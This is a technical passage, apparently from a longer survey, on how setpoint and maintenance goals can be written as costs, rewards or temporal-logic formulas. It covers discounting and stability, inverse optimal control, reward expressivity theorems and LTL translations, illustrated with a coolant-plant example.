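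Reducing the weight on effort shrinks the lasting error without eliminating it. With a cost of x² + ru², the error is 2r/(4 + r), so a weight of r = 0.1 leaves about 0.05 degrees. The error disappears only at r = 0, when the cost function no longer penalises effort and the agent has no reason to avoid violent control movements.

Another remedy, used by Gaitsgory and colleagues, is to penalise the difference between the control and the value that holds the system at the setpoint. With a cost of x² + (u + 1)², the best steady state is x = 0 and u = −1, where the cost is zero and the infinite sum is finite again. But the designer has to know the disturbance to write −1 into the cost. If the disturbance turns out to be 1.5, an agent that minimises this cost settles at u = −1.4, 0.2 degrees from the setpoint.

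A designer who doesn't know the disturbance can penalise changes in the control, by using a cost of x² plus the squared change in control from the previous step. A constant control then adds no penalty, so holding x = 0 against a constant disturbance has zero cost, whatever the disturbance's size. The state has to include the previous control, and the agent still has to find the control value that cancels the disturbance, for instance by integral action. This objective is also summed over time but has no lasting error at its optimum, so the 0.4-degree error came from what was penalised at each step, not from the summing.

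### Discounting and stability

Discounting is the other common way to make the infinite sum finite. In the example with a disturbance and the original cost x² + u², discounting increases the lasting error. Cooling takes effort now and lowers the temperature later, so a lower γ reduces the weight of the benefit relative to the effort. The optimal lasting error is (2 − γ)/(1 + 1.5γ), which is 0.41 at γ = 0.99, 0.47 at γ = 0.9 and 0.86 at γ = 0.5. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) proves for a broader class of problems that the optimal steady state under discounting generally depends on the discount factor.

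More seriously, the deviation may never settle under the discounted optimum. For example, in the undisturbed plant x′ = 1.1x + u, the deviation grows by 10 per cent a step if left alone. If the cost is x² + 100u² and γ = 0.9, the optimal controller reduces the deviation by about 5 per cent a step. With γ = 0.8, the optimal controller lets it grow by 2 per cent a step, so after 100 steps it is more than seven times its original size. The growth never stops, but the agent gains nothing by preventing it, because discounting shrinks the future costs faster than they grow. The optimum stabilises this plant only if γ is above about 0.83.

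A controller can have a finite discounted cost even if it is unstable. According to *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026), the discounted cost of a linear controller is finite, under certain assumptions, exactly when the closed loop would be stable if its growth per step were multiplied by √γ. At γ = 0.99, a deviation can grow by 0.5 per cent a step for ever and still have a finite cost. *Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Discount Factors* (2026) adds that discounting the penalty on the control can also produce unbounded states, and that research on stabilisation uses undiscounted costs.

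Discounting can make a stable plant unstable, and raising γ a little is not always an improvement. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a system with two state variables that returns slowly to its setpoint if left alone. For γ below 0.02, the optimal controller hardly acts and the system stays stable. For γ between 0.02 and 0.12, the controller lowers the cost of the next few steps but makes later deviations grow, so the system is unstable. Above 0.12, it is stable again.

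De Brusse and colleagues cite an earlier result that, under standard conditions, a linear plant with a quadratic cost is stable under its optimal controller if γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the plant. If the plant has a single state variable whose deviation grows by a factor a per step, any γ above 1/a is enough, whatever the weight on effort. For growth of 10 per cent per step, 1/a is about 0.91. If the controller acts twice as often, the deviation grows by about 5 per cent between actions, and 1/a rises to about 0.95. A value of γ that works for one control interval may therefore be too low for a shorter one.

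A more general test compares the cost of the present step with the cost still to come. Let V be the lowest discounted cost from the present state and g the cost of the present step. Under the optimal policy V = g + γV′, where V′ is the value at the next step, and so

V′ − V = ((1 − γ)V − g)/γ.

If g is greater than (1 − γ)V at every state other than the setpoint, V falls at every step until the system reaches the setpoint. Since V measures the system's distance from the setpoint in terms of cost, the system approaches the setpoint as V falls. Control theorists call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function.

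Gaitsgory and colleagues prove a version of this for nonlinear plants in continuous time. Their discount rate C corresponds to γ = e^(−C) per unit of time, and they require the running cost to be at least K times the value V, for some K greater than C. V then falls at a rate of at least K − C. They also show that the condition holds for small enough C if the controller can bring the plant to its setpoint quickly enough from any starting state. The longer this may take, the smaller C must be. If the agent can only approximate the optimal controls, V may stop falling before it reaches zero, and the system then settles in a neighbourhood of the setpoint.

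Such tests are sufficient but can require a much higher γ than the plant needs. In the example with 10 per cent growth, a test that counts the squared error in g but not the effort succeeds only when γ is above about 0.955, although 0.83 is enough. In de Brusse and colleagues' example, one test from earlier work requires a γ of at least 0.97 and their own improved test requires 0.30, while the true limit is 0.12. An engineer with an accurate linear model can check the closed loop directly, so the tests are more useful to a learning agent that has estimated V but has no such model.

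For general nonlinear plants the guarantees are weaker. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves semiglobal practical stability. From any bounded set of starting states, the designer can bring the system as close to the target as desired by moving γ towards 1, but the system may never converge to the target exactly. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to plants with random disturbances and proves recurrence, which means that the system keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target. The system may leave between visits, so recurrence alone is not enough if the coolant must always stay in its band.

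When γ has to stay low, perhaps because a learning agent has little data, the designer can require stability separately. De Brusse and colleagues search for the stabilising controller closest to the discounted optimum. In their example, its cost was less than 0.1 per cent above the optimum at every value of γ. At least in this small system with an exact model, the discounted cost barely distinguished a controller that holds the setpoint from one that lets the state grow without limit, so the designer had to add stability as a separate requirement.

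### Which regulators minimise a cost

LQR finds the optimal controller for a given cost. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding every cost for which a given controller is optimal. The inverse problem makes precise Hanson's suggestion that a thermostat-controlled furnace is in effect maximising reward. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) summarises Kalman's question as whether every stabilising feedback law for a linear system is optimal for some meaningful cost, and Kalman's answer was no.

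A controller can hold a setpoint even if no positive weights on squared error and squared effort would make it optimal. One example is a plant whose deviation x grows at a rate equal to its size when uncontrolled, so that dx/dt = x + u, with the controller u = −kx. Any gain k above 1 stabilises the plant. Starting from a deviation of 1, a gain of 1.5 gives a total squared error of 1 and a total squared effort of 2.25. A gain of 2 gives 0.5 and 2, so it is better than 1.5 under any positive weights. The weaker controller uses more total effort because it lets the deviation persist and has to keep acting against it.

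Kalman's general condition is that a stable control law for a linear plant with a single control is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the size of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. If the loop is cut at the control and a sine wave is sent in, the return difference is the gap between that wave and the one that comes back, as a multiple of the wave sent in. In a plant that is stable without control, feedback divides the effect of a disturbance at each frequency by the size of the return difference, so the condition means that feedback never amplifies a disturbance. The gain of 1.5 fails because the size of its return difference is 0.5 at zero frequency, while the gain of 2 meets the condition exactly.

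If any formula counted as a cost, every regulator would trivially be a maximiser. For example, the controller u = −1.5x minimises (u + 1.5x)², which is zero whenever the control follows that rule. This cost only restates the rule and gives no reason to hold the temperature at 300 °C. A cost in squared error and squared effort is more informative because it predicts how the controller should change if the plant or the weight on effort changes. Obermayer and Muckler, in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, applied the inverse problem to human operators, for whom a cost of this kind would describe what they are trading off.

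Controllers with integral action can pass Kalman's test if the accumulated deviation counts as part of the state. For the plant dx/dt = −x + u, let z be the accumulated deviation. The controller u = −x − z minimises the integral of x² + z² + u². If the designer doubles the integral gain, so that u = −x − 2z, the loop is still stable, but the controller no longer minimises any cost with nonnegative weights on the squares of deviation, accumulated deviation and effort. An engineer might still choose it to remove constant disturbances faster.

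Even the controller that passes is optimal for its reward only when the plant has no disturbance. With a constant disturbance of 1, it still brings the deviation to zero without being given the size of the disturbance, but z settles at 1 and u at −1, which costs 2 per unit of time. A controller with the size of the disturbance built in could reach zero deviation with z = 0, at a cost of 1 per unit of time.

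## Theorems on which goals a reward function can express

Kalman's inverse problem is to determine which controllers minimise a quadratic cost. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues start from a task instead, and ask whether any Markov reward makes an agent carry it out. The reward can be any function of the current state and action, so when the answer is no, no formula based only on those two will work.

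### Three meanings of "task"

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and chooses a reward for a learning agent, Bob. The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and Alice takes its discount factor as given. She can define the task by listing the acceptable policies, by ranking policies, or by ranking trajectories (fixed-length sequences of states and actions). Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. At the plant, she could list every policy that keeps the coolant in its band, rank policies by how many hours a year they lose, or rank whole days by how the temperature behaved.

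A reward function expresses the task if the returns it produces agree with Alice's list or ranking. For a list, all acceptable policies must have the same return from the start state, and every other policy must have a lower return. A looser version lets the returns of acceptable policies differ, as long as each is higher than the return of every unacceptable policy.

Some maintenance tasks meet even the strict version. For example, Alice might list exactly the policies that are certain to keep the coolant in its band for ever. If at least one such policy exists, the familiar reward of 1 inside the band and 0 outside expresses the task, because only those policies earn the full return.

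### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each meaning of "task", some combination of task and environment has no suitable Markov reward. Their proof uses a task with two states and two actions, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state but either pairing is acceptable.

At the plant, suppose that day and night shifts alternate and that either of two pumps can do the cooling. The state records only which shift it is. The operator wants each pump to rest for one shift in two, so the acceptable policies are pump 1 by day with pump 2 by night, and the reverse. Using the same pump in both shifts is unacceptable. Let V(1,2) be the return of using pump 1 by day and pump 2 by night, starting with a day shift. It equals

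V(1,2) = (day reward for pump 1 + γ × night reward for pump 2)/(1 − γ²).

The two acceptable policies together use each pump once by day and once by night. So do the two unacceptable ones, and therefore

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal for every reward function and every γ, so no reward function can rank the policies this way.

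The equation also rules out the strict version in some cases where the looser one can be met. Suppose the operator only wants pump 1 to run in at least one of the two shifts, so three policies are acceptable. If all three have the same return, as the strict version requires, the equation gives the fourth policy that return too. The designer can meet the looser version by giving pump 1 a higher reward than pump 2.

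Resting each pump is a reasonable maintenance goal, and the designer can express it by adding the last pump used to the state and giving a reward of 1 for each switch. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Abel and colleagues consider what a reward can express when the description of the plant's state is fixed.

They also tested how often the problem arises in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting, and in nearly all settings some lists had no suitable reward. The share of lists with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random lists are a poor guide to the tasks people want, because a list such as "every policy that keeps the coolant in the band" has far more structure.

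### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. For each policy it considers, it computes how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Every requirement on returns is therefore a linear condition on the unknown rewards, so linear programming can search for rewards that meet them all.

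The procedure only has to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, meaning unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state changes, each an improvement, can turn any policy into an optimal one. The optimal policy must be acceptable, because a series leading from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one would have to pass through a neighbour, which the conditions make worse than the starting policy. A series starting from an unacceptable policy also passes through a neighbour, so the unacceptable policy can be no better than that neighbour.

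In the pump example, the neighbours are the two policies that use one pump throughout. The program looks for a positive gap ε such that V(1,1) + ε ≤ V(1,2) and V(2,2) + ε ≤ V(2,1). Adding these inequalities and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0, which contradicts ε being positive, so the program finds no reward.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task description, but the description can be enormous. A plant with 50 states and two actions has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about a million billion. The procedure also requires unrestricted reward values. If they must come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard for rankings of policies, so no efficient general method is known.

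The reward's designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An engineer who doesn't know which of two cooling systems a plant has may therefore be unable to write one reward that covers both, even if writing a reward for either system alone would be easy.

In a test of the procedure, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without entering a fire, and 35 per cent of its moves slipped sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, in which the agent, when next to the fire, aimed at right angles to its direction of travel and relied on slips to make progress. With the reward designed by the procedure, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different ones.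 Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the designed reward had an advantage, because Alice had built it from a list of the policies she accepted. A designer who already has such a list could install one of its policies directly.

### The "steady state" counterexample

A second counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions. The agent starts in the left state, and action 2 keeps it there. Alice accepts only the first of these policies:

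| Policy | Action in left state | Action in right state | States visited | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 2 | 1 | left, left, left, … | r/(1 − γ) |
| Unacceptable | 2 | 2 | left, left, left, … | r/(1 − γ) |

Here r is the reward for action 2 in the left state. The policies differ only in the right state, which neither visits, so their returns are always equal.

Bowling and colleagues call this the "steady state" type of counterexample. Both policies stay in the left state for ever, and both are optimal under a reward of 1 for action 2 in that state and 0 for everything else. The reward only fails to distinguish them by what they would do in a situation that never arises, so the counterexample doesn't show that rewards cannot express maintenance.

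An engineer could still have reason to care about that difference. Suppose two policies hold the coolant at 300 °C, but only one would open the relief valve at 340 °C. If the engineer's model rules out 340 °C, no reward within the model can separate the policies, and the model may be wrong. If the model gives 340 °C a small probability, a reward can separate them, but only slightly. With a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 340 °C and a loss of 100 for the wrong response, the expected returns differ by 0.0001. A learning agent would need a great deal of experience to detect so small a difference.

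### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling and colleagues start from an operator's preferences between histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. They use four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under risk. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the operator prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence means that an operator who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

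Continuity is a strong assumption for the operator of a nuclear plant. Let A be a normal year with slightly more electricity, B a normal year and C a meltdown. The axiom implies that the operator would accept some chance of a meltdown, perhaps a tiny one, in exchange for the extra electricity.

Independence conflicts with some ordinary safety limits. Suppose a regulator allows a power plant at most a 1 per cent chance of leaving the band in a year. Plan A produces 900 units of electricity and has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the band. Plan B produces 1,000 units but has a 1.6 per cent chance, so the operator must choose A. If a coin toss decides whether the plant runs at all that year, the overall chances fall to 0.5 and 0.8 per cent. Both are within the limit, so the operator prefers B because it produces more. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar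 reversal for constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one expected sum while keeping another above a limit.

According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the four axioms hold exactly when the operator ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility, a number assigned to each history. This utility is enough to define a kind of additive reward. The designer can set each hour's reward to the change in utility over that hour, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete record.

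Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom about time. Let t be one transition, meaning one observation and action, and let A and B be two possible continuations. If u is the utility, the axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. Putting t first can shrink all differences between continuations by a common factor, but it can't reverse them or change some more than others. The five axioms together hold exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that

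u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h.

The factor γ(t) determines the form of the objective. If it is the same number below 1 for every transition, the objective is a discounted return. If it is always 1, the objective is a total or average reward. Where it is 0, the sum stops, as at the end of an episode.

For endless runs, Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if its expected utility over the first n steps is higher for every n beyond some point. For the pump and the tank with γ(t) = 1, the tank's total stays at 300 hours and the pump's expected total passes 300 at hour 357, so the pump is better. They prove that a policy with a higher average reward is always better under this rule. When the averages are equal, the policy with the higher bias is better.

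The two counterexamples violate different assumptions. In the steady-state case, Alice prefers one of two policies that produce the same histories, which violates the assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between their outcomes. The pump-resting task violates the fifth axiom. For the night, the operator prefers whichever pump was not used that day, but multiplying the same difference in utility by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot make it positive in one case and negative in the other.

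### Whether an earlier excursion changes later hours

The fifth axiom gives a practical test for a maintenance goal, which is whether an hour outside the band changes how much the following hours matter. The result differs across four goals for the plant.

| Goal | Effect of an earlier hour out of band | Fifth axiom |
|---|---|---|
| As many hours in band as possible | Later hours matter as much as before | Holds, γ(t) = 1 |
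| No hour out of band | Later hours no longer matter | Holds, γ(t) = 0 after a bad hour |
| At most one hour out of band | Later hours matter more | Fails |
| Smallest expected value of the largest error | Some differences shrink more than others | Fails |

The second goal passes even though it depends heavily on the past. The designer can give a reward of −1 for an hour out of band and 0 for any other hour, and set the discount factor γ(t) to 0 after an hour out of band and 1 after any other. The utility of a history is then −1 if the coolant ever left the band and 0 otherwise. The state needs no flag to record an excursion, because the discount factor of 0 ends the sum at the first one. With a constant discount factor of 1, the episode would need to end there instead.

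The third goal fails because one bad hour uses up the allowance. The operator can still meet the goal after a first hour out of band, but not after a second. The difference in utility between spending an hour in band and spending it out of band is therefore zero at the start of a run and positive after one bad hour, and no multiplier can turn zero into a positive number.

For the fourth goal, suppose three continuations have largest errors of 1, 2 and 5 degrees. If an hour with an error of 3 degrees precedes each one, the largest errors become 3, 3 and 5. The difference between the first two continuations falls from 1 to 0, which requires γ(t) = 0. The difference between the first and the third falls from 4 to 2, which requires γ(t) = 0.5. Since γ(t) cannot have both values, the goal has no Markov reward on the original state.

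Adding memory to the state fixes both failures. If the state includes the number of bad hours so far, the designer can penalise only the second bad hour. If it includes the largest error so far, the designer can penalise each hour by the amount it raises that figure, and the penalties add up to the largest error. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer observe more than the agent does, including the output of a small program that keeps such records. At a real plant, the designer would have to find out whether an excursion weakens a pipe or uses up a legal allowance, and record that in the state.

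### Comparing rewards, averages and temporal logic

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of writing an objective. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may choose actions at random, but the probabilities can depend only on the current state.

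None of discounted reward, average reward and linear temporal logic is more expressive than the others. A temporal-logic objective scores a policy by the probability that a formula such as "always in the band" comes true. For each kind of objective, Subramani and colleagues find a ranking of policies that it can't express but the other two can.

Discounted reward cannot express some rankings that jump suddenly. Suppose a policy opens the wrong valve with probability p each hour, which shuts the plant down permanently. As with the pump's chance of failure, average reward and the chance of staying in the band forever both rank p = 0 first and all other values of p equally below it. A discounted return changes continuously with p, so if it were the same for every p above zero, it would also be the same at zero. So no Markov reward with a discount factor below 1 can produce this ranking.

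Adding a flag to the state doesn't remove this limitation. Subramani and colleagues prove that the same limitation applies to reward machines, in which the reward can also depend on a finite memory of the past. The flag objective can express "always" only because it has no discounting.

An operator probably wouldn't want this ranking anyway, since it treats a policy that lasts a day on average as equal to one that lasts a century. Discounted reward distinguishes the two and also makes p = 0 optimal. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because agents often fail to find the optimal policy in practice, and a ranking also guides them among imperfect ones. By that reasoning, the smooth discounted ranking is the better guide in this example.

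Temporal logic fails when the operator needs to compare degrees of success. A formula is either true or false for a given course of events, so in a plant without randomness it can sort deterministic policies into only two classes. If three policies leave the coolant out of band for one, two and three hours a day, no formula can rank them in that order, but a discounted or average reward can. An average reward can't distinguish policies that differ only on the first day, though a discounted reward can, as can a formula that requires the coolant to stay in band on that day.

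A more general formalism can assign any number to each infinite course of events, and it ranks policies by the expected value of that number. It can express everything that the three can, but it can't express a goal of reaching at least a 99 per cent chance of success while being indifferent to any higher chance, because an expected value that rewards success keeps rising with the probability of success. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general, but they leave that question to later work. Their comparison also assumes a constant discount factor, so it doesn't cover the varying factor in Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

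### Utilities over endless histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI by using scores for whole histories. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, giving more weight to simpler ones. It takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under this weighted mixture.

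Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions after a finite time, so the utility function must also be defined for histories that end early. One approach treats the end of the history as the agent's death, after which it receives zero reward. If a setpoint agent's reward is minus its error, no future can total more than zero, so the agent has a reason to cause its own death. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such suicidal behaviour in agents with only negative rewards.

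Their alternative is to treat the break as ignorance of what comes next and assume the worst possible continuation. For the setpoint reward, the worst continuation would be the largest possible error from then on, so the agent gains nothing by ending the history. They add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify such pessimism. A designer could also avoid the problem by giving a reward of 1 for each hour in the band and 0 otherwise, since death would then be no better than the worst future.

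A utility function is continuous if the first n steps of any history determine its utility more and more closely as n grows. That is, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share those n steps both approach the utility of the full history. Wyeth and Hutter use this condition to prove that an optimal policy exists.

They also give an example with no optimal policy. The agent can take action 1 at any time. The first time it does so, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. It receives nothing at any other step, and there is no discounting. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting for ever gives 0. The utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits for ever, because after any number of steps of waiting the agent can still get a reward close to 1, but the whole history is worth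 0.

Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss maintenance goals, but their definition applies to them directly. A utility function could give a history 1 if the coolant stays in the band forever and 0 if it ever leaves. However long the coolant has stayed in the band, it could still leave in the next hour, so the lowest possible utility remains 0. A history in which it never leaves has utility 1, so the function is not continuous.

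A discounted count of hours in the band is continuous. If two histories agree for the first n hours, everything that follows can change the count by at most

γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + … = γⁿ/(1 − γ),

which approaches zero as n grows. With γ = 0.99, the future can change the count by up to 100 at the start, by about 0.66 after 500 hours and by about 0.004 after 1,000 hours. Discounting makes the utility continuous by making the distant future almost irrelevant, which is also why it can favour the tank over the pump.

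An optimal policy can exist despite the discontinuity. A policy that is certain to keep the coolant in the band is optimal, because it scores 1, the maximum. Even without such a policy, "in band for ever" has an optimal policy in any given environment if the numbers of actions and possible sensor readings are finite. For each n, some policy has the best chance of lasting n hours. Infinitely many of these policies share the same first action, infinitely many of those also respond in the same way to each possible first reading, and so on. The shared choices make up a single policy. Its chance of lasting any number of hours is at least the limit of the best chances as n grows, so its chance of lasting for ever is also at least that limit, and no policy can have a higher one. The limit may be zero, as it is when the choice is between the pump and the tank, and then every policy is optimal.

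Achievement goals don't have this guarantee. Suppose the operator has one attempt to start the plant, and an attempt in hour t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t. Waiting another hour always improves the chance of success, but an operator who waits forever never starts the plant, so this goal has no optimal policy. The example needs infinitely many states, because a model with finitely many could not represent a chance that keeps improving forever.

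## Stating "always" and "eventually always" in temporal logic

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a designer can state that the coolant stays in its band forever without using any numbers. A formula combines propositions about single moments with operators that link moments. If p stands for "the coolant is in its band", then G p means that p holds now and at every later step, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step.

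### Four statements about the band

The two operators give four statements about the plant:

| Statement | Formula | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in band | G p | No | Yes |
| Eventually in band | F p | Yes | No |
| In band again and again | G F p | No | No |
| Eventually in band for good | F G p | No | No |

One hour at 306 °C makes "always" false, and one hour at 300 °C makes "eventually" true. No finite record can settle the other two statements, because after a thousand hours in the band the coolant can still leave for good, and after a thousand hours outside it can still return and stay. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) matches three of the formulas to standard reinforcement learning exercises. Keeping a pole upright is an "always" task, driving a car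 to the top of a hill is an "eventually" task, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it upright is an "eventually always" task.

"Eventually in band" is an achievement goal, while "always in band" and "eventually always in band" are maintenance goals. "Eventually always" allows a cold start and any finite number of lapses. But it sets no deadline, so a plant can be out of band for any finite time and still satisfy it.

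"Again and again" is too weak to count as maintenance for most plants. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must visit one state again and again but earns a reward of 1 per step only in another. If the agent stays in the rewarded state for k steps between visits, its average reward is k/(k + 2). With k = 998 the average is 0.998, and the agent still satisfies the statement with certainty. Similarly, a plant rewarded for running hot could satisfy the statement by returning to its band for one hour a year.

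Designers can combine statements to close such gaps. They might require the coolant to always be below 340 °C and to eventually settle between 295 and 305 °C and stay there. They can also set a fixed period, such as "in band for the next 100 hours", and can then always tell from a record of those hours whether the requirement was met.

### Paying once for leaving the band

"Always" translates exactly into the undiscounted penalty of 1 for first leaving the band, described earlier. The expected return is minus the probability of ever leaving, so it ranks all policies, including those far from optimal, in the same order as the probability of "always". Likewise, "eventually" translates into a reward of 1 for first entering the band. Adding rewards is sufficient in both cases because at most one of them is nonzero.

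The translation fails with discounting. Suppose one policy has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the band immediately and otherwise never leaves, while another is certain to leave after 300 hours. They satisfy "always" with probabilities 0.9 and 0. With γ = 0.99, their expected returns are −0.1 and −0.049, so the policy that is certain to leave the band ranks higher. The ranking is correct only when γ is above about 0.992. If the second policy lasted 3,000 hours, γ would have to be above about 0.9992, so no single discount factor is right for every plant.

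The same method can't express "again and again" or "eventually for good". No finite record can show whether either statement is true, so there is no step at which to give the one-time reward or penalty.

### Why average reward misses "eventually for good"

Maximising average reward can favour a policy that never settles in the band, even though average reward seems better suited to these two statements because it also ignores what happens in any finite stretch of time. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each hour the coolant is in the band and 0 for each hour outside it. A settling policy has a 0.6 chance of holding the coolant in the band for ever, and otherwise the coolant never enters the band. A cycling policy keeps the coolant in the band for seven hours in every ten, without end. The cycling policy has the higher expected average reward, 0.7 compared with 0.6, but its probability of achieving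 "eventually for good" is 0, compared with 0.6 for the settling policy.

Changing the rewards for hours inside and outside the band doesn't help as long as an hour inside earns more, because the cycling policy spends a larger expected share of its time there and so still has the higher average. A penalty for each exit from the band can correct the ranking. With a penalty of c, the cycling policy averages 0.7 − c/10, which is below 0.6 once c is greater than 1. But if each cycle lasted 1,000 hours, c would have to be greater than 100. So the designer has to know something about how slowly the plant can cycle.

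Average reward can also misrank policies when the goal is for an event to happen "again and again". *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to produce the event every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 chance of producing it at every step and a 0.5 chance of never producing it. The first policy is better for this goal, but its average reward is 0.1, while the second's is 0.5.

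### A reward that depends on the environment

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that this dependence on the environment is a general weakness of rewards. In their example, an agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action 1 leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action 2 leads through a safe state to the goal with probability 1 − p; otherwise, the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. Action 1 never succeeds, so action 2 is better for every p below 1.

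The designer gives a reward of 1 for the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The expected returns are

action 1: 0.64 − 0.8r

action 2: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr.

Action 2 has the higher return when r(1 − 5p) is greater than 0.8p. If p is 0.1, r has to be above 0.16, and if p is 0.15, r has to be above 0.48. If p is 0.3, no positive r works. An agent stuck in the bad state spends five times as much discounted time there as one that passes through it, so action 2 has 1.5 times the expected penalty of action 1, and a larger penalty lowers its return further relative to action 1.

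A designer could avoid this problem by using the flag described earlier to give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without passing through a bad state, and 0 otherwise. Action 1 then has a return of 0 and action 2 a return of 0.64(1 − p), so the ranking is correct for every p below 1. The return is still a discounted sum of rewards, so the example shows a problem with penalising each step in a bad state, not with adding rewards. Littman and colleagues attribute the success of their alternative to the memory it adds to the state.

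Memory doesn't remove every effect of discounting. A safe route that took ten steps would have a discounted reward of about 0.11, while a two-step route with a 20 per cent chance of entering a bad state would score 0.51.

### Geometric linear temporal logic

Littman and colleagues propose an alternative called geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which every temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at each step. "Always p" then means p holds for the next k steps, where k is random, and "eventually p" means p becomes true within k steps.

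Let μ be the chance that the operator continues for another step, and suppose the coolant has a chance ε of leaving the band each hour. The probability of satisfying the geometric "always" is

(1 − μ)/(1 − μ + με).

With μ = 0.9, this probability is 1 when ε is zero, 0.991 when ε is 0.001 and 0.917 when ε is 0.01. The probability of the ordinary "always" drops from 1 when ε is zero to 0 at both of the other values. Littman and colleagues consider ordinary LTL too unforgiving for learning because of this jump, since no finite number of trials can distinguish a risk of zero from an extremely small one. With the geometric version, an error of 0.001 in the estimated risk changes the probability by less than 0.01.

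The smoothness comes from replacing "for ever" with a random period, so μ has the same role as the discount factor γ in the pump and tank example. The designer has to choose μ just as carefully.

"Eventually always" nests one operator inside the other, so it needs two such choices. The coolant has to complete a stretch of random length in the band before a separate random deadline. A cycling policy can do this whenever the required stretch is shorter than its seven hours in the band.

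### Translating the statements with automata

Most later translations keep ordinary LTL and add memory with a finite-state automaton that reads the sequence of events step by step. Some of its steps count as accepting, and the formula is true if accepting steps can recur forever. These automata can express all ω-regular objectives, a somewhat broader class that includes every LTL formula.

The automaton for "eventually for good" has two states, waiting and committed. The agent chooses when to commit, in effect declaring that the coolant will stay in the band from then on. Each hour in the band after that is an accepting step. If the coolant leaves the band after the agent commits, the attempt fails.

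According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues were the first, in 2014, to propose LTL goals for agents that learn without a model of the environment. They gave positive rewards for good steps of an automaton and negative rewards for bad ones. Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to Sadigh and colleagues' claim that, with suitable settings, this method produces a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty whenever such a policy exists.

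In one counterexample, an agent may stay permanently in either of two cells but must never enter a third. Its first move takes it to one of the two acceptable cells, so it can be certain of success by staying there. Sadigh and colleagues' method uses a separate reward function for each acceptable ending, so each function rewards only one of these cells. If the agent lands in the other, it leaves and risks entering the forbidden cell. If each move is equally likely to go in either of two directions, the agent succeeds with probability 2/3 under either reward function.

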